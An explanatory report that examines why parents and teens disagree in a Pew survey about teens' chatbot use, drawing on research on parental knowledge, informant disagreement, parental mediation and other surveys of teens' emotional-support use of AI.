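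Poor parental controls cannot account for the whole gap, since many parents learn about a teen's chatbot use without software. Controls that companies have added since autumn 2025 could not have influenced the answers parents gave Pew that autumn.

### What teens tell their parents

Parents may learn about their teen's chatbot use mainly when the teen mentions it. This explanation draws on a long line of research into parental knowledge, or what parents know about a child's activities, friends and whereabouts.

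Until about 2000, psychologists generally held that parents gain this knowledge by monitoring their children, and that monitoring keeps children out of trouble. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, challenged the first part of that view with a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. They noticed that earlier questionnaires on "monitoring" had mostly asked how much parents knew, not what parents did to find out. So they measured knowledge separately from three possible sources of it:

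- disclosure, when the child volunteers information;
- solicitation, when parents ask questions;
- control, when parents require the child to tell them about plans and companions.

Children's disclosure predicted parents' knowledge more strongly than either of the things parents did. According to *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*, a paper on a later group of Swedish adolescents, disclosure is the strongest predictor of what parents know, and parents often overestimate both their own knowledge and how much their children tell them.

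If this holds for Pew's survey, many of the parents who answered "yes" had heard about the chatbot use from their teen, and in many of the "not sure" families the subject had never come up. Teens aren't necessarily keeping it secret. Many probably see no more reason to mention asking ChatGPT a question than to mention looking something up.

Later studies have qualified Stattin and Kerr's work, mostly by giving parents a larger role. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that most of what parents know comes from disclosure, but dispute that monitoring matters only for the information it produces. A teenager who knows that a parent could check a phone's location may behave differently even if the parent never looks. In the three studies they found that tested the idea, parental knowledge accounted for only 6% to 34% of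 the link between monitoring and young people's behaviour. These findings concern the effects of monitoring and don't challenge Stattin and Kerr's account of where parents' knowledge comes from.

A second qualification, which bears more directly on Pew's gap, is that parents may be able to influence how much their teens tell them. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* reports that when parents in a given family asked more questions, their adolescents told them more, and the reverse was also true. In *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16, and got a more mixed result. Parents' questions predicted more voluntary disclosure later, but the effect disappeared when the researchers used a broader measure that also counted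 how much adolescents kept secret.

Parents also tend to know less about their teens as the teens get older. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence* combines 31 studies that followed adolescents over time. It found that parents' knowledge fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out scores are. Teens also became more secretive and told their parents less, though the drop in disclosure was smaller than the drop in knowledge. These changes are small, but they suggest a prediction that Pew's data could test. If disclosure explains the gap, parents of 17-year-olds should be less able to report their teens' chatbot use than parents of 13-year-olds who use chatbots just as much.

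None of these studies covered chatbots, and their findings may not apply to chatbot use. The questionnaires covered matters such as where adolescents go and whom they see, which happen away from home and which teens sometimes have reason to hide. Parents may be able to see chatbot use themselves, such as when a teen uses one for homework at the kitchen table. The link between how much teens disclose and how much parents know is also a correlation. In families where teens talk freely, parents might have noticed the same things without being told.

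### Parents who don't recognise a chatbot

A parent can see a teen's chatbot conversation and still not realise that the teen is talking to a program. In the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues studied, parents named a specific product less often than teenagers did (45% of posts versus 67%) and more often wrote about "AI" or "bots". The researchers paraphrase one parent as asking whether a child's messages were with an AI or with real people.

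Parents who have never used a chatbot would presumably make this mistake more often. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives figures for the age groups to which most parents of teenagers belong. They come from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, separate from the survey of parents and teens:

| | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 61% | 42% |
| Used chatbots in 2024 | 41% | 25% |
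| Have heard "a lot" about chatbots | 52% | 35% |
| Extremely or very confident in using them | 23% | 12% |

Roughly four in ten of the younger group and nearly six in ten of the older group do not report using chatbots. When Pew Research Center asked adults whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 10% said they were not sure. People who cannot always tell whether they have read AI-generated text themselves may well miss it on someone else's phone.

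The same figures also count against this explanation, because 61% of adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots, almost the same share as the 64% of teens. McClain and colleagues describe the parents in their survey as "already quite familiar with chatbots", since more than nine in ten had heard of them. Parents who have heard of ChatGPT might not recognise Character.ai on a phone, but most teen users would have ChatGPT on the screen. However, the adult figures include people without teenagers and date from four months after the parents answered.

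Adults' use rose by about 20 points in both age groups between 2024 and 2026, although Pew changed the wording of the question. If unfamiliarity with chatbots is the main cause, the gap should narrow as more parents use them. Pew could test this explanation with data it already has, because it asked parents how much they had heard about chatbots. If the explanation is right, parents who had heard "a lot" should be less likely to answer "not sure", and their answers should match their own teen's more often.

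### How accurate the answers are

The gap could also come partly from the survey's design, which questioned only one parent per household and left out families that refused consent. The word "ever" may also contribute, because a parent asked whether a teen ever uses chatbots may think of regular use, while the teen may count having tried one months ago.

Teens can also be wrong about themselves. Several studies have compared what adolescents say about their phones with what the phones recorded, and the errors run in both directions:

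- *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* covers 495 adolescents. Their estimates of social media use over the past year were about 12% lower than the use their phones recorded. When they reported on the tracking period just after it ended, the averages were almost identical.
- *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity* reports the opposite error, with adolescents overestimating their time on social media by a factor of two.
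- In *Passive Sensing of Preteens’ Smartphone Use*, 79% of the children reported less screen time than their phones recorded. Their estimates still rose and fell with actual use, with a correlation of 0.49 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their parents' estimates showed no significant correlation with the phone records.

The third study suggests that a child's answer, though imperfect, can be much more accurate than a parent's, but it included fewer than 70 children, all younger than Pew's teens. All three studies measured time, which is harder to estimate than it is to remember whether one has ever used a chatbot.

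Some teens may still answer inaccurately, saying "yes" to seem up to date or "no" because their school or parents forbid chatbot use. Exaggeration alone would explain the 13-point gap only if one in five of the teens who said "yes" were non-users. Nothing in these studies suggests false answers on that scale to such a simple question. If teens under-report instead, the gap between parents' answers and actual use is wider than 13 points.

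### Disagreement between informants

Psychologists who assess children's mental health routinely question several "informants" about the same child, such as a parent, a teacher and the child. They have known for decades that informants often disagree. Two large reviews, one of 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986 and the other of 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014, each found an average correlation of 0.28 between informants' reports (cited in De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022, *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*).

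That average includes teachers and other informants. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* (Giannakopoulos and Prassou, 2026) found correlations between parents' and adolescents' reports of 0.33 for inattention and 0.32 for hyperactivity. Agreement between parents and children is therefore usually weak, even on questionnaires about behaviour that a parent sees every day.

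If parents' and teens' "yes" answers had a weak correlation of 0.28 in the 100 families used earlier to illustrate Pew's totals, parent and teen would both say "yes" in about 39 families and neither would in about 24. Only the teen would say "yes" in 25 families, and only the parent would in 12. The gap would still be 13 points, but parents' and teens' answers would not match in more than a third of families. The real correlation is unknown and may be higher, because chatbot use is at least partly observable. *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies* notes that informants agree more about behaviour that others can observe than about feelings.

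Researchers have two competing theories of why informants disagree. One is that disagreement reflects error. A depressed parent, for example, may notice and remember more of a child's bad behaviour than a teacher does. The other is that children behave differently in different places, so a parent who sees a calm child at home and a teacher who sees a disruptive one at school can both be right. De Los Reyes and colleagues argue that the past 15 years of evidence favour the second theory, and that researchers who treat disagreement only as error lose information. They compare informants to a journalist's sources, who are chosen because each sees a different part of the story. Giannakopoulos and Prassou also advise against treating any one informant as universally more accurate.

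This approach is harder to apply to Pew's question, which is about a fact. Whether a child is inattentive depends on the setting and the observer's standards, but whether a teen has used a chatbot does not, and the teen is better placed to know. The approach is better suited to questions of judgement, such as whether a teen relies on chatbots too much, but it also applies to what happens between parents and teens. In the studies combined in *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, for example, parents reported asking fewer questions as their children grew older, but the adolescents reported no such decline.

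### A teen who uses Snapchat's chatbot once a month

Suppose a 15-year-old opens Snapchat every day and asks My AI, the app's chatbot, a question about once a month. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* reports that My AI was the second most used AI tool of its kind among adolescents in the United Kingdom in 2024. *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* (Gallagher, 2025) notes that 20% of teens in the United States told Pew they use Meta AI, which Meta builds into its social media apps.

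My AI answers in conversation, so the accurate reply to Pew's question is "yes". But the three chatbots that the question gives as examples are all products that people can open on their own. The teen may think of My AI as part of Snapchat and answer "no", or may forget a single exchange three weeks ago. The mother knows about Snapchat and sees it in use every evening. No new app appears on the phone to alert her, and she may not know that Snapchat contains a chatbot. The teen has little reason to mention it. Their answers could combine in several ways:

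| Teen | Mother | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Widens it, and the mother is mistaken |
| Yes | Not sure | Widens it, although the mother has made no error |
| Yes | Yes | None, even if she is thinking of ChatGPT on a school laptop |
| No | Yes | Narrows it, although the teen is the one who is mistaken |
| No | No | None, although both are mistaken |

Researchers also disagree on how to count a teen who asks Snapchat's My AI a question once a month. Maheux and colleagues left Snapchat and Meta's apps out of their study of typed messages because those apps are not mainly chatbots. Berkane and colleagues included My AI and counted any post that mentioned it. Pew let respondents decide what counted, so a mother and a teen who both know about the monthly question could still give different answers.

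## Whether parents talk with their teens about chatbots

In Pew's survey, 54% of parents said they ever talk with their teen about using AI chatbots, and 42% said they don't. The other 4% had never heard of chatbots. Among the 1,401 parents who were asked the question, 56% said they do and 44% said they don't. Allowing for the margin of error, between 51% and 57% of all US parents of teens would say they talk about it.

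Slightly more parents talk with their teen about chatbots (54%) than say their teen uses one (51%). At least 3 in every 100 parents therefore talk about chatbots with a teen who, as far as they know, may not use them. Pew Research Center has not published how many parents gave each combination of answers, so the true number could be as high as 45 in 100.

### What "ever talk" covers

The full question was "Do you ever talk with your teen about using artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots?" A mother can answer yes if she once said over dinner that ChatGPT shouldn't write anyone's essays, or if she goes through her son's chats with him every Sunday. A teen showing a parent how to plan a trip with Gemini would also count. An argument about whether AI will take people's jobs probably would not, because it isn't about using a chatbot.

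Pew hasn't published any questions about what the conversations covered, how often they happened or who started them. Who started them matters most for the perception gap, because research suggests that parents learn more from what teens volunteer than from asking. Pew also hasn't published a question asking teens whether their parents talk with them about chatbots, so there is no teen figure to compare with the parents' 54%. The questions Pew has held back may still fill these gaps.

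The answer options were in the present tense, "Yes, I do" and "No, I don't", but McClain and colleagues write in a chart heading that about four in ten parents "have never talked to their teen about chatbots". A father who had one conversation about ChatGPT two years ago could honestly have picked either answer, so the share who have never talked about chatbots may be a little below 42%.

The 54% may also be too high. Parents are expected to talk with their children, and people tend to over-report doing what is expected of them. In the published list of questions, this one also comes right after eight items on whether the parent would be okay with various uses of chatbots. If Ipsos asked them in that order, parents had just been thinking about chatbots and would have more easily recalled a half-forgotten remark about them.

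### Talking as a form of parental mediation

Researchers call what parents do to guide or limit their children's media use "parental mediation". The idea comes from studies of television, which *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use* (Livingstone and Helsper, 2008) sums up in three strategies. In active mediation, parents talk about what is on the screen while the child is watching. In restrictive mediation, they set rules about time, place or content, with or without an explanation. In co-use, they stay and share the experience without commenting on it.

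They then tested whether parents handled the internet the same way, using a British survey from early 2004. Parents went through a list of 24 rules and practices, and on average said they used seven or eight. When the researchers looked at which practices tended to go together, they found four groups:

- active co-use, which combines talking with sitting alongside the child;
- restrictions on interacting with other people online;
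- technical restrictions, such as filters;
- monitoring.

Talking and co-use, separate strategies for television, had merged into one.

Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, brought the framework to chatbots by interviewing 12 families about tools such as ChatGPT. Their four strategies are close to the older ones:

| Strategy | What the parent does | An example |
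|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Discusses rules or risks | Explaining that ChatGPT can make things up |
| Restrictive | Limits access | Deleting Character.AI from a phone |
| Supervision | Watches without taking part | Reading the chat history |
| Co-use | Takes part in the chat | Asking Gemini a question together |

Pew's question covers only the first row, and does so loosely. In the television research, a conversation had to happen during use to count as active mediation, whereas Pew's parents could count one held at any time. The questions published so far don't cover supervision, co-use or restrictions, so some of the 42% who don't talk about chatbots may have blocked the apps, and others may read the chats without saying so. Still, the strategies often go together. In the 2004 survey, parents who scored high on active co-use also tended to restrict online contact (a correlation of 0.63),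 so many of Pew's 42% may well be doing little supervising or restricting either.

The evidence conflicts on whether talking protects children. Livingstone and Helsper found that restricting 12- to 17-year-olds' contact with others online was associated with fewer online risks, but active co-use was not. A report for Safer Internet Day 2012 by EU Kids Online, a European research project, found that active mediation was associated with lower risk and less harm. It drew on a much larger survey of 25,142 children aged 9 to 16 in 25 countries. Both results are correlations and predate chatbots like ChatGPT by a decade or more.

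### Asking children, or asking about recent months

In other surveys, figures for family conversations about AI range from 14% to 57%. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions asked.

The result closest to Pew's comes from a survey of children, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The polling company SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from March 18 to 26, 2026, about six months after Pew's fieldwork, and reached them through parents on its own panel. The survey asked whether "one of your parents or guardians" had talked with them about how to use AI safely. Of all the children, 56% said yes and 44% said no. Among those aged 13 to 17, Pew's age group, 57% said yes and 43% said no.

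A press release from Common Sense Media (2026) rounds the 44% down to "more than 4 in 10", which is accurate. A summary on SSRS's website rounds it up to "nearly half", which is a stretch. The summary also describes these children as never having had "a conversation" with their parents about AI safety. That fits the question, but readers could easily take it to mean no conversation about AI at all. A child whose parents have talked with them about AI only in relation to homework could answer no.

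The match between Pew's 54% and the children's 57% is partly luck, because the surveys asked different questions. Common Sense Media asked children about conversations on AI safety, a narrower subject than using chatbots, which would tend to lower its figure. Two other differences would tend to raise it. Common Sense Media defined AI to include search summaries, image generators and writing assistants, which gives families more to talk about. And a child could say yes if either parent had talked with them, while Pew asked one parent about their own conversations. If half of mothers and 40% of fathers in two-parent homes talk with their children about AI, the share of children with at least one parent who does could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how often both parents in the same home do. The similar figures therefore don't show that parents and children would agree about whether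 they had talked.

Surveys that ask parents whether they have discussed "appropriate" use get much lower figures. According to Berkane and colleagues, the preprint *Parent-Child AI Discussions Are Uncommon* (Liu, Wang and Yip, 2026) found that only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. *What Do Parents Know about Generative AI in Schools?*, a report from the American education research centre CRPE, gives a similar result from a summer 2024 survey of more than 1,800 households. Only 14% of parents had discussed appropriate uses of generative AI with their child, rising to 21% among those with a child in secondary school. About three in ten of the people counted as parents were grandparents, other relatives or carers.

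| Source | Who answered | What they had talked about | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Parents of 13- to 17-year-olds | Using chatbots, ever | 54% |
| Common Sense Media | Children aged 9 to 17 | Using AI safely, ever | 56% |
| Liu, Wang and Yip | Parents | Appropriate AI use, past six months | About 20% |
| CRPE | Parents and other carers | Appropriate uses of generative AI | 14% |

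The six-month limit alone could account for the difference between a fifth and 54%. Suppose that 54% of parents talk about chatbots, each once every 15 months. In any given six months, 40% of that group would have had a conversation, which is about 22% of all parents. The subject was also narrower, because a parent can talk about chatbots without discussing which uses are appropriate. CRPE's survey had no six-month limit, but it took place more than a year before Pew's, when fewer families had anything to discuss. It also included children in elementary school, for whom the figure was 7%.

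If the six-month figure is right, Pew's 54% probably includes many parents for whom the subject comes up once or twice a year.

### Whether talking would close the gap

If parents don't know whether their teen uses chatbots, the obvious remedy is to ask. Berkane and colleagues recommend conversation over monitoring, since parents are unlikely to find out about some uses, such as emotional support, unless the child describes them. Applied to Pew's 13-point gap, the argument would go like this:

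1. The gap exists largely because some parents don't know that their teen uses chatbots.
2. A parent who talks with a teen about chatbots finds out whether the teen uses them.
3. Many of the parents who don't know are also parents who don't talk.
4. If they started talking, the share of parents who report use would rise towards the teens' 64%.

Many parents probably don't know whether their teen uses chatbots, since 28% told Pew they weren't sure. It is less clear that talking would inform them. A parent can warn a teen about cheating with chatbots without learning whether the teen uses them, and the warning gives the teen a reason to keep quiet. Common Sense Media's survey gives some idea of how much children hold back. Of those who had used AI chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of that group told a trusted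 adult the last time it happened, and 53% did not. But the group was small, at roughly 140 children, and such an experience is harder to bring up than asking ChatGPT about a maths problem.

Nobody outside Pew knows how many parents neither talk with their teen about chatbots nor report that their teen uses one. Out of every 100 parents, 46 don't talk about chatbots (counting the 4 who have never heard of them) and 49 don't report use. The number in both groups could be anywhere from 4 to 46, and would be about 24 if the two answers were unrelated among the parents who got both questions. If it is close to 46, almost every parent who doesn't report use also doesn't talk about chatbots, and conversation could make a big difference to what parents know. If it is close to 4, most parents who don't report use already talk with their teen about chatbots.

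If Pew published the breakdown and it showed that parents who talk with their teens about chatbots are much more likely to know about their teens' use, the argument that talking informs parents would look stronger. But knowing could also lead to talking. For example, a mother might see ChatGPT open on her daughter's laptop and bring it up that evening. Parents like her would produce the same pattern in the data.

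Among children who use AI, 59% told Common Sense Media that a parent had talked with them about safety, compared with 36% of those who don't use it. Among daily users, the share was about two-thirds. Age explains little of the difference, because teens were only 4 points more likely than 9- to 12-year-olds to have had such a talk. The most likely explanation is that parents often notice their children using AI and respond to it, although a conversation might also make a child curious enough to try a chatbot. EU Kids Online found a similar link between more active mediation by parents and more online activities, which could also run in either direction.

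A third factor might explain both why some parents talk with their teens about chatbots and why they know their teens use them. Parents who use chatbots themselves would find it easier to raise the subject and to recognise a chatbot on their teen's screen. Income could also play a role, since McClain and colleagues found that higher-income parents more often report that their teen uses chatbots and more often talk about it. The subtitle of Liu, Wang and Yip's preprint lists school communication, parents' beliefs and experience with AI as associated with discussion. Digital skills also seem to affect which strategy parents choose. An article co-written by Livingstone and Helsper (2017) reports that restriction is more common where the parent or the child has weaker skills.

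An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose 100 teens all use chatbots, and half have a parent who also uses them. Of those 50 parents, 80% know about their teen's use and 80% talk with their teen about it. Of the other 50, 40% know and 40% talk. Within each group, parents who talk are no more likely to know than those who don't. Yet across all 100 families, 40 of the 60 parents who talk know about the teen's use (67%), compared with 20 of the 40 who don't talk (50%). Someone reading only those totals would wrongly conclude that talking helps parents know.

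Following the same families over time can show which came first. The two studies described earlier that linked parents' questions to teens' disclosure modestly support the argument, though neither was about chatbots. Asking questions is also a better way to find something out than the conversations Pew asked about, in which the parent may have done all the talking.

An experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of parents to talk with their teens about chatbots, then survey every parent and teen a month later. They would need to compare each parent's answer with their own teen's, because the overall gap can widen even as parents become better informed. For example, in 100 families, only the teen might report use in 23 and only the parent in 10, a gap of 13 points. If conversations corrected all 10 parents who wrongly said yes, but only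 5 of the 23 who hadn't reported real use, 15 more parents would have the right answer and the gap would grow to 18 points.

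## Which uses parents accept

Pew asked parents whether they would "be okay with" their teen using chatbots for each of eight purposes. Parents could answer yes, no or not sure. A yes means acceptance, and parents could give it whether or not their teen had ever used a chatbot for that purpose.

Accepting a use is different from permitting it. A mother who is okay with ChatGPT for homework may still ban it on school nights, and a father who dislikes the idea of his son confiding in a chatbot may never have said so. Parents can also accept a use without knowing whether their teen uses chatbots. In Pew's survey, 79% of parents accepted chatbots for finding information, but only 51% said their teen uses chatbots at all. At least 28% of parents therefore accept this use but did not say their teen uses chatbots. A parent can also be okay with a teen spending an evening making silly pictures without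 believing that it does the teen any good.

McClain and colleagues report these results for all parents, next to which the table sets the share of all teens who said they had ever used a chatbot for the same purpose:

| Use | Parents: OK | Parents: not OK | Parents: not sure | Teens who have done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 79% | 6% | 11% | 57% |
| Fun or entertainment | 69% | 11% | 16% | 47% |
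| Creating or editing images or videos | 66% | 14% | 15% | 38% |
| Summarising an article, book or video | 64% | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| Help with schoolwork | 58% | 23% | 15% | 54% |
| Getting news | 50% | 24% | 21% | 19% |
| Casual conversation | 28% | 45% | 23% | 16% |
| Emotional support or advice | 18% | 58% | 20% | 12% |

The 4% of parents who had never heard of chatbots appear in none of the columns.

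For every use, the share of parents who accept it is larger than the share of teens who have done it. This doesn't show that teens keep to what their own parents accept, because the parents' figures include those whose teens never use a chatbot, and a teen may have no interest in something a parent would allow. The clearest case is news, which half of parents are okay with but only 19% of teens have tried.

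### Schoolwork

Parents' acceptance and teens' use are closest for schoolwork, where 58% of parents accept using chatbots and 54% of teens report doing so. That 4-point difference could be due to chance. For the other seven uses, the difference ranges from 6 points for emotional support to 31 points for news.

The two figures are close because teens use chatbots so much for schoolwork. Of teens who use chatbots, 85% have had help with it. Their parents are less keen on this use, with 58% accepting chatbots for homework and 69% accepting them for fun.

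Pew has not published parents' reasons, but cheating is a likely one. In the same survey, 59% of teens said students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. "Help with schoolwork" can mean anything from explaining fractions to writing the essay, and many parents would accept the first but not the second. When Pew asked teens about particular tasks, 48% said they had used chatbots to research a topic for school, 43% to solve a maths problem and 35% to edit something they wrote. One in ten said they do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The published questions for parents don't separate these uses, so parents with different uses in mind answered the same question.

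### Emotional support

Emotional support or advice is the only use that a majority of parents reject. In Pew's survey, 18% were okay with it, 58% were not and 20% were not sure. The majority is too large to be plausibly due to sampling error.

Forty-five percent of parents reject teens using chatbots for casual conversation, and 23% are unsure. Among parents who gave a definite answer, 62% reject this use, compared with 76% for emotional support. Parents therefore seem uneasy about chatbots as company in general, and more so when feelings are involved.

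Of all teens, 12% said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. This is the figure to compare with the 18% of all parents who accept this use. The share among the 894 teens who use chatbots is also 18%, but it matches the parents' figure only by coincidence.

The phrase "emotional support or advice" is also slightly ambiguous, because a teen who asked Gemini which laptop to buy could count that as advice. Most people probably understood the item to mean advice about feelings or relationships, but teens who read it more broadly would raise the 12% figure. Both questionnaires used the phrase, so parents who read it broadly could also raise the share who accept this use.

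### Teens who do it against a parent's wishes

The 58% and the 12% don't show whether teens are going behind their parents' backs, because together, the totals are consistent with either possibility.

In 100 families that match Pew's figures, 12 teens have used a chatbot for emotional support, while 18 parents are okay with that use and 58 are not. The share of families in which a teen has done this against a parent's wishes could be anywhere from 0%, if all 12 teens are children of the 18 parents who are okay with it, to 12%, if all are children of the 58 who are not. If parents' views had no connection with what their teens do, the share would be 58% of 12, or about 7%.

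The true figure may be lower than 7%, since teens probably do more of what their parents accept. It could be higher if the teens who turn to chatbots are the ones who get on badly with their parents. We would need matched figures to know which is the case.

The same calculation gives a higher maximum for schoolwork. In every 100 families, 54 teens use chatbots for schoolwork and 23 parents disapprove of that use, so both could be true in anywhere from 0 to 23% of families, or about 12% if the two answers are unrelated. Homework may well be a more common source of conflict than emotional support, although emotional support gets more attention.

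Teens who use a chatbot against a parent's wishes also aren't necessarily disobeying, because many of these parents may never have mentioned the subject. Among all parents, 42% say they don't talk with their teen about using chatbots.

### Why surveys give such different rates

Other organisations have published much higher figures than Pew's 12% for emotional or social use of AI, some several times as high. Much of the difference arises because they counted different things.

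A survey by the Jed Foundation, an American nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teens and young adults, shows how much wording matters. It covered more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. The Jed Foundation (2026) reported in July that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Nearly a third had used it for advice on relationships or solving problems, and just over one in ten had talked to it for companionship. All three figures come from the same students in the same months, so neither age nor date can explain why the first is more than four times the last.

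The Jed Foundation's three-in-five figure measures how students felt when they used AI, not what they wanted from it. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 17-year-old who turns to a chatbot when overwhelmed and has it put her tasks in order. She would count towards that figure, but if Pew asked her its question, she might reasonably answer that she has never had emotional support from a chatbot.

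When the full results came out in October 2026, NPR reported that nearly two-thirds of the students used AI both for schoolwork and as a companion or when in distress. The Jed Foundation's press release for those results, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), reports only that "more than half" used it when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. NPR's figure may be a share of AI users, not of all students. Neither figure is nationally representative, because the students attended 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's programmes.

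Age makes a large difference too. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND, a research organisation, surveyed 1,009 people in that age range in November 2025, a month after Pew's fieldwork ended. But the sample includes 18- to 21-year-olds, whose odds of using chatbots this way were 3.65 times those of 12- to 14-year-olds after adjusting for other traits, according to the journal article on the survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026).

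An earlier survey of the same age range allows a rough comparison with Pew. HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI* reports the survey's rates as 13.1% overall and 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. If there were equal numbers of people at each age, the rate for 12- to 17-year-olds was about 7%. If that rate then grew in proportion to the overall rate, it would have reached about 10% by November 2025. That is close to Pew's 12%, so including young adults could explain most of the apparent disagreement between 19% and 12%.

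The figures depend on when the survey was done and how often someone must use a chatbot this way to be counted. Use is growing fast, from 13.1% to 19.2% between those two surveys, though part of that rise may come from wording, since HealthDay lists sadness, anger and nervousness, while RAND's list adds stress, which is very common. Both Pew's 12% and RAND's 19.2% include people who did it only once. In the later survey, about 43% of those who had sought advice did so at least monthly, which is 8% of the whole sample.

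The highest rates come from the broadest definitions. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports on a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) explains that "companions" in this sense include ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager uses them to talk about the day or to role-play. Common Sense Media (2025) later said three in four teens use AI for companionship, and counted help with emotions and mental health as companionship. A teen who once role-played with a chatbot could be among those three-quarters, so the survey doesn't show that three-quarters of teens seek mental health support from AI (six times Pew's figure), though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

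Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites another figure, from the Rithm Project, that 18% of American teens use AI for "personal and relational support". This category is wider than emotional support but much narrower than companionship.

| Source | Ages | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Ever getting emotional support or advice | 12% |
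| The Rithm Project, cited by Hopelab | Teens | Personal and relational support | 18% |
| RAND | 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| The Jed Foundation | Middle and high school | Any use of AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |
| Common Sense Media | 13–17 | Ever using an AI companion | Nearly 75% |

Pew's wording best fits teens who deliberately seek emotional support from chatbots. The share who did so in late 2025 seems to be between 10% and 20%, and it is probably higher now.

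### Reasons for parents' reluctance

One reason to object to teens using chatbots for emotional support is that chatbots may handle distress badly. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published a risk assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots had become better at responding to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. The assessment came out six weeks after Pew's fieldwork, so it can't have shaped parents' answers, and it describes the chatbots of a year ago. Moore, Kelly and Dvir, two clinical psychologists and a child psychiatrist, raise a similar concern in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026). They point out that most teens use general-purpose chatbots that nobody designed or validated for mental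 health support.

In the Jed Foundation's October 2026 results, students who used AI for emotional support, advice or companionship tended to be lonelier and have poorer mental health and a greater history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that both may be true.

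Part of the link also comes from how one of the measures is defined. A student who is never sad, stressed or lonely can't have used AI while feeling that way, while one who feels that way every week has many more chances to do so. Even if AI had no effect on anyone's mood, students who reported using it in distress would have worse mental health on average. This applies less to companionship, which a happy student could also seek.

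The other survey released that week gives little sign that teens are devoted to chatbots. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents Common Sense Media's survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Of the teens, 77% had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of those users said they enjoy it "a lot". Asked for the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT. Supreet Mann, the organisation's research director, suggests that many of them may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine. However, the article doesn't report how common emotional use is, and a small group could be very attached even if average enjoyment is low.

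Many other adults share the parents' doubts. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, published in August:

| Effect on people who use chatbots for support | With loneliness | With depression | With stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots do more to hurt | 39% | 36% | 29% |
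| Chatbots do more to help | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

The shares of adults who see more harm than help are well below the 58% of parents who are not okay with their teen getting emotional support from chatbots. One explanation is that Pew asked adults about "people" and parents about their own child, and most parents apply a stricter standard to their own child. Another is that parents can object to something without believing it does harm, for example because they want their teen to come to them instead.

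Adults' doubts don't seem to come from unfamiliarity. Younger adults use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, yet those under 30 were the most likely to say that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness (49%, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over). Older adults were more often unsure.

People were much more evenly divided about stress. Among adults aged 30 to 49, the age group of many parents of teens, 28% said chatbots do more to hurt and 25% said they do more to help. A 15-year-old in NPR's article described repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether he would be okay after a chemistry test. Pew's question for parents covers both that boy and a teenager with severe depression, and a parent might well answer differently for each.

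### The case for more acceptance

Hopelab argues that AI matters most to struggling young people who face barriers to mental health care. It cites research by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation in which about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed them with generative AI. Those who faced barriers to care were the most likely to have done so. A teenager on a waiting list for care may have no alternative to a chatbot.

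RAND's survey only partly supports this. About as many young people had sought advice from chatbots (19.2%) as had received counselling from a professional (19.8%). However, McBain and colleagues found that those who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot this way. Many users were therefore already in contact with a doctor and used the chatbot as well.

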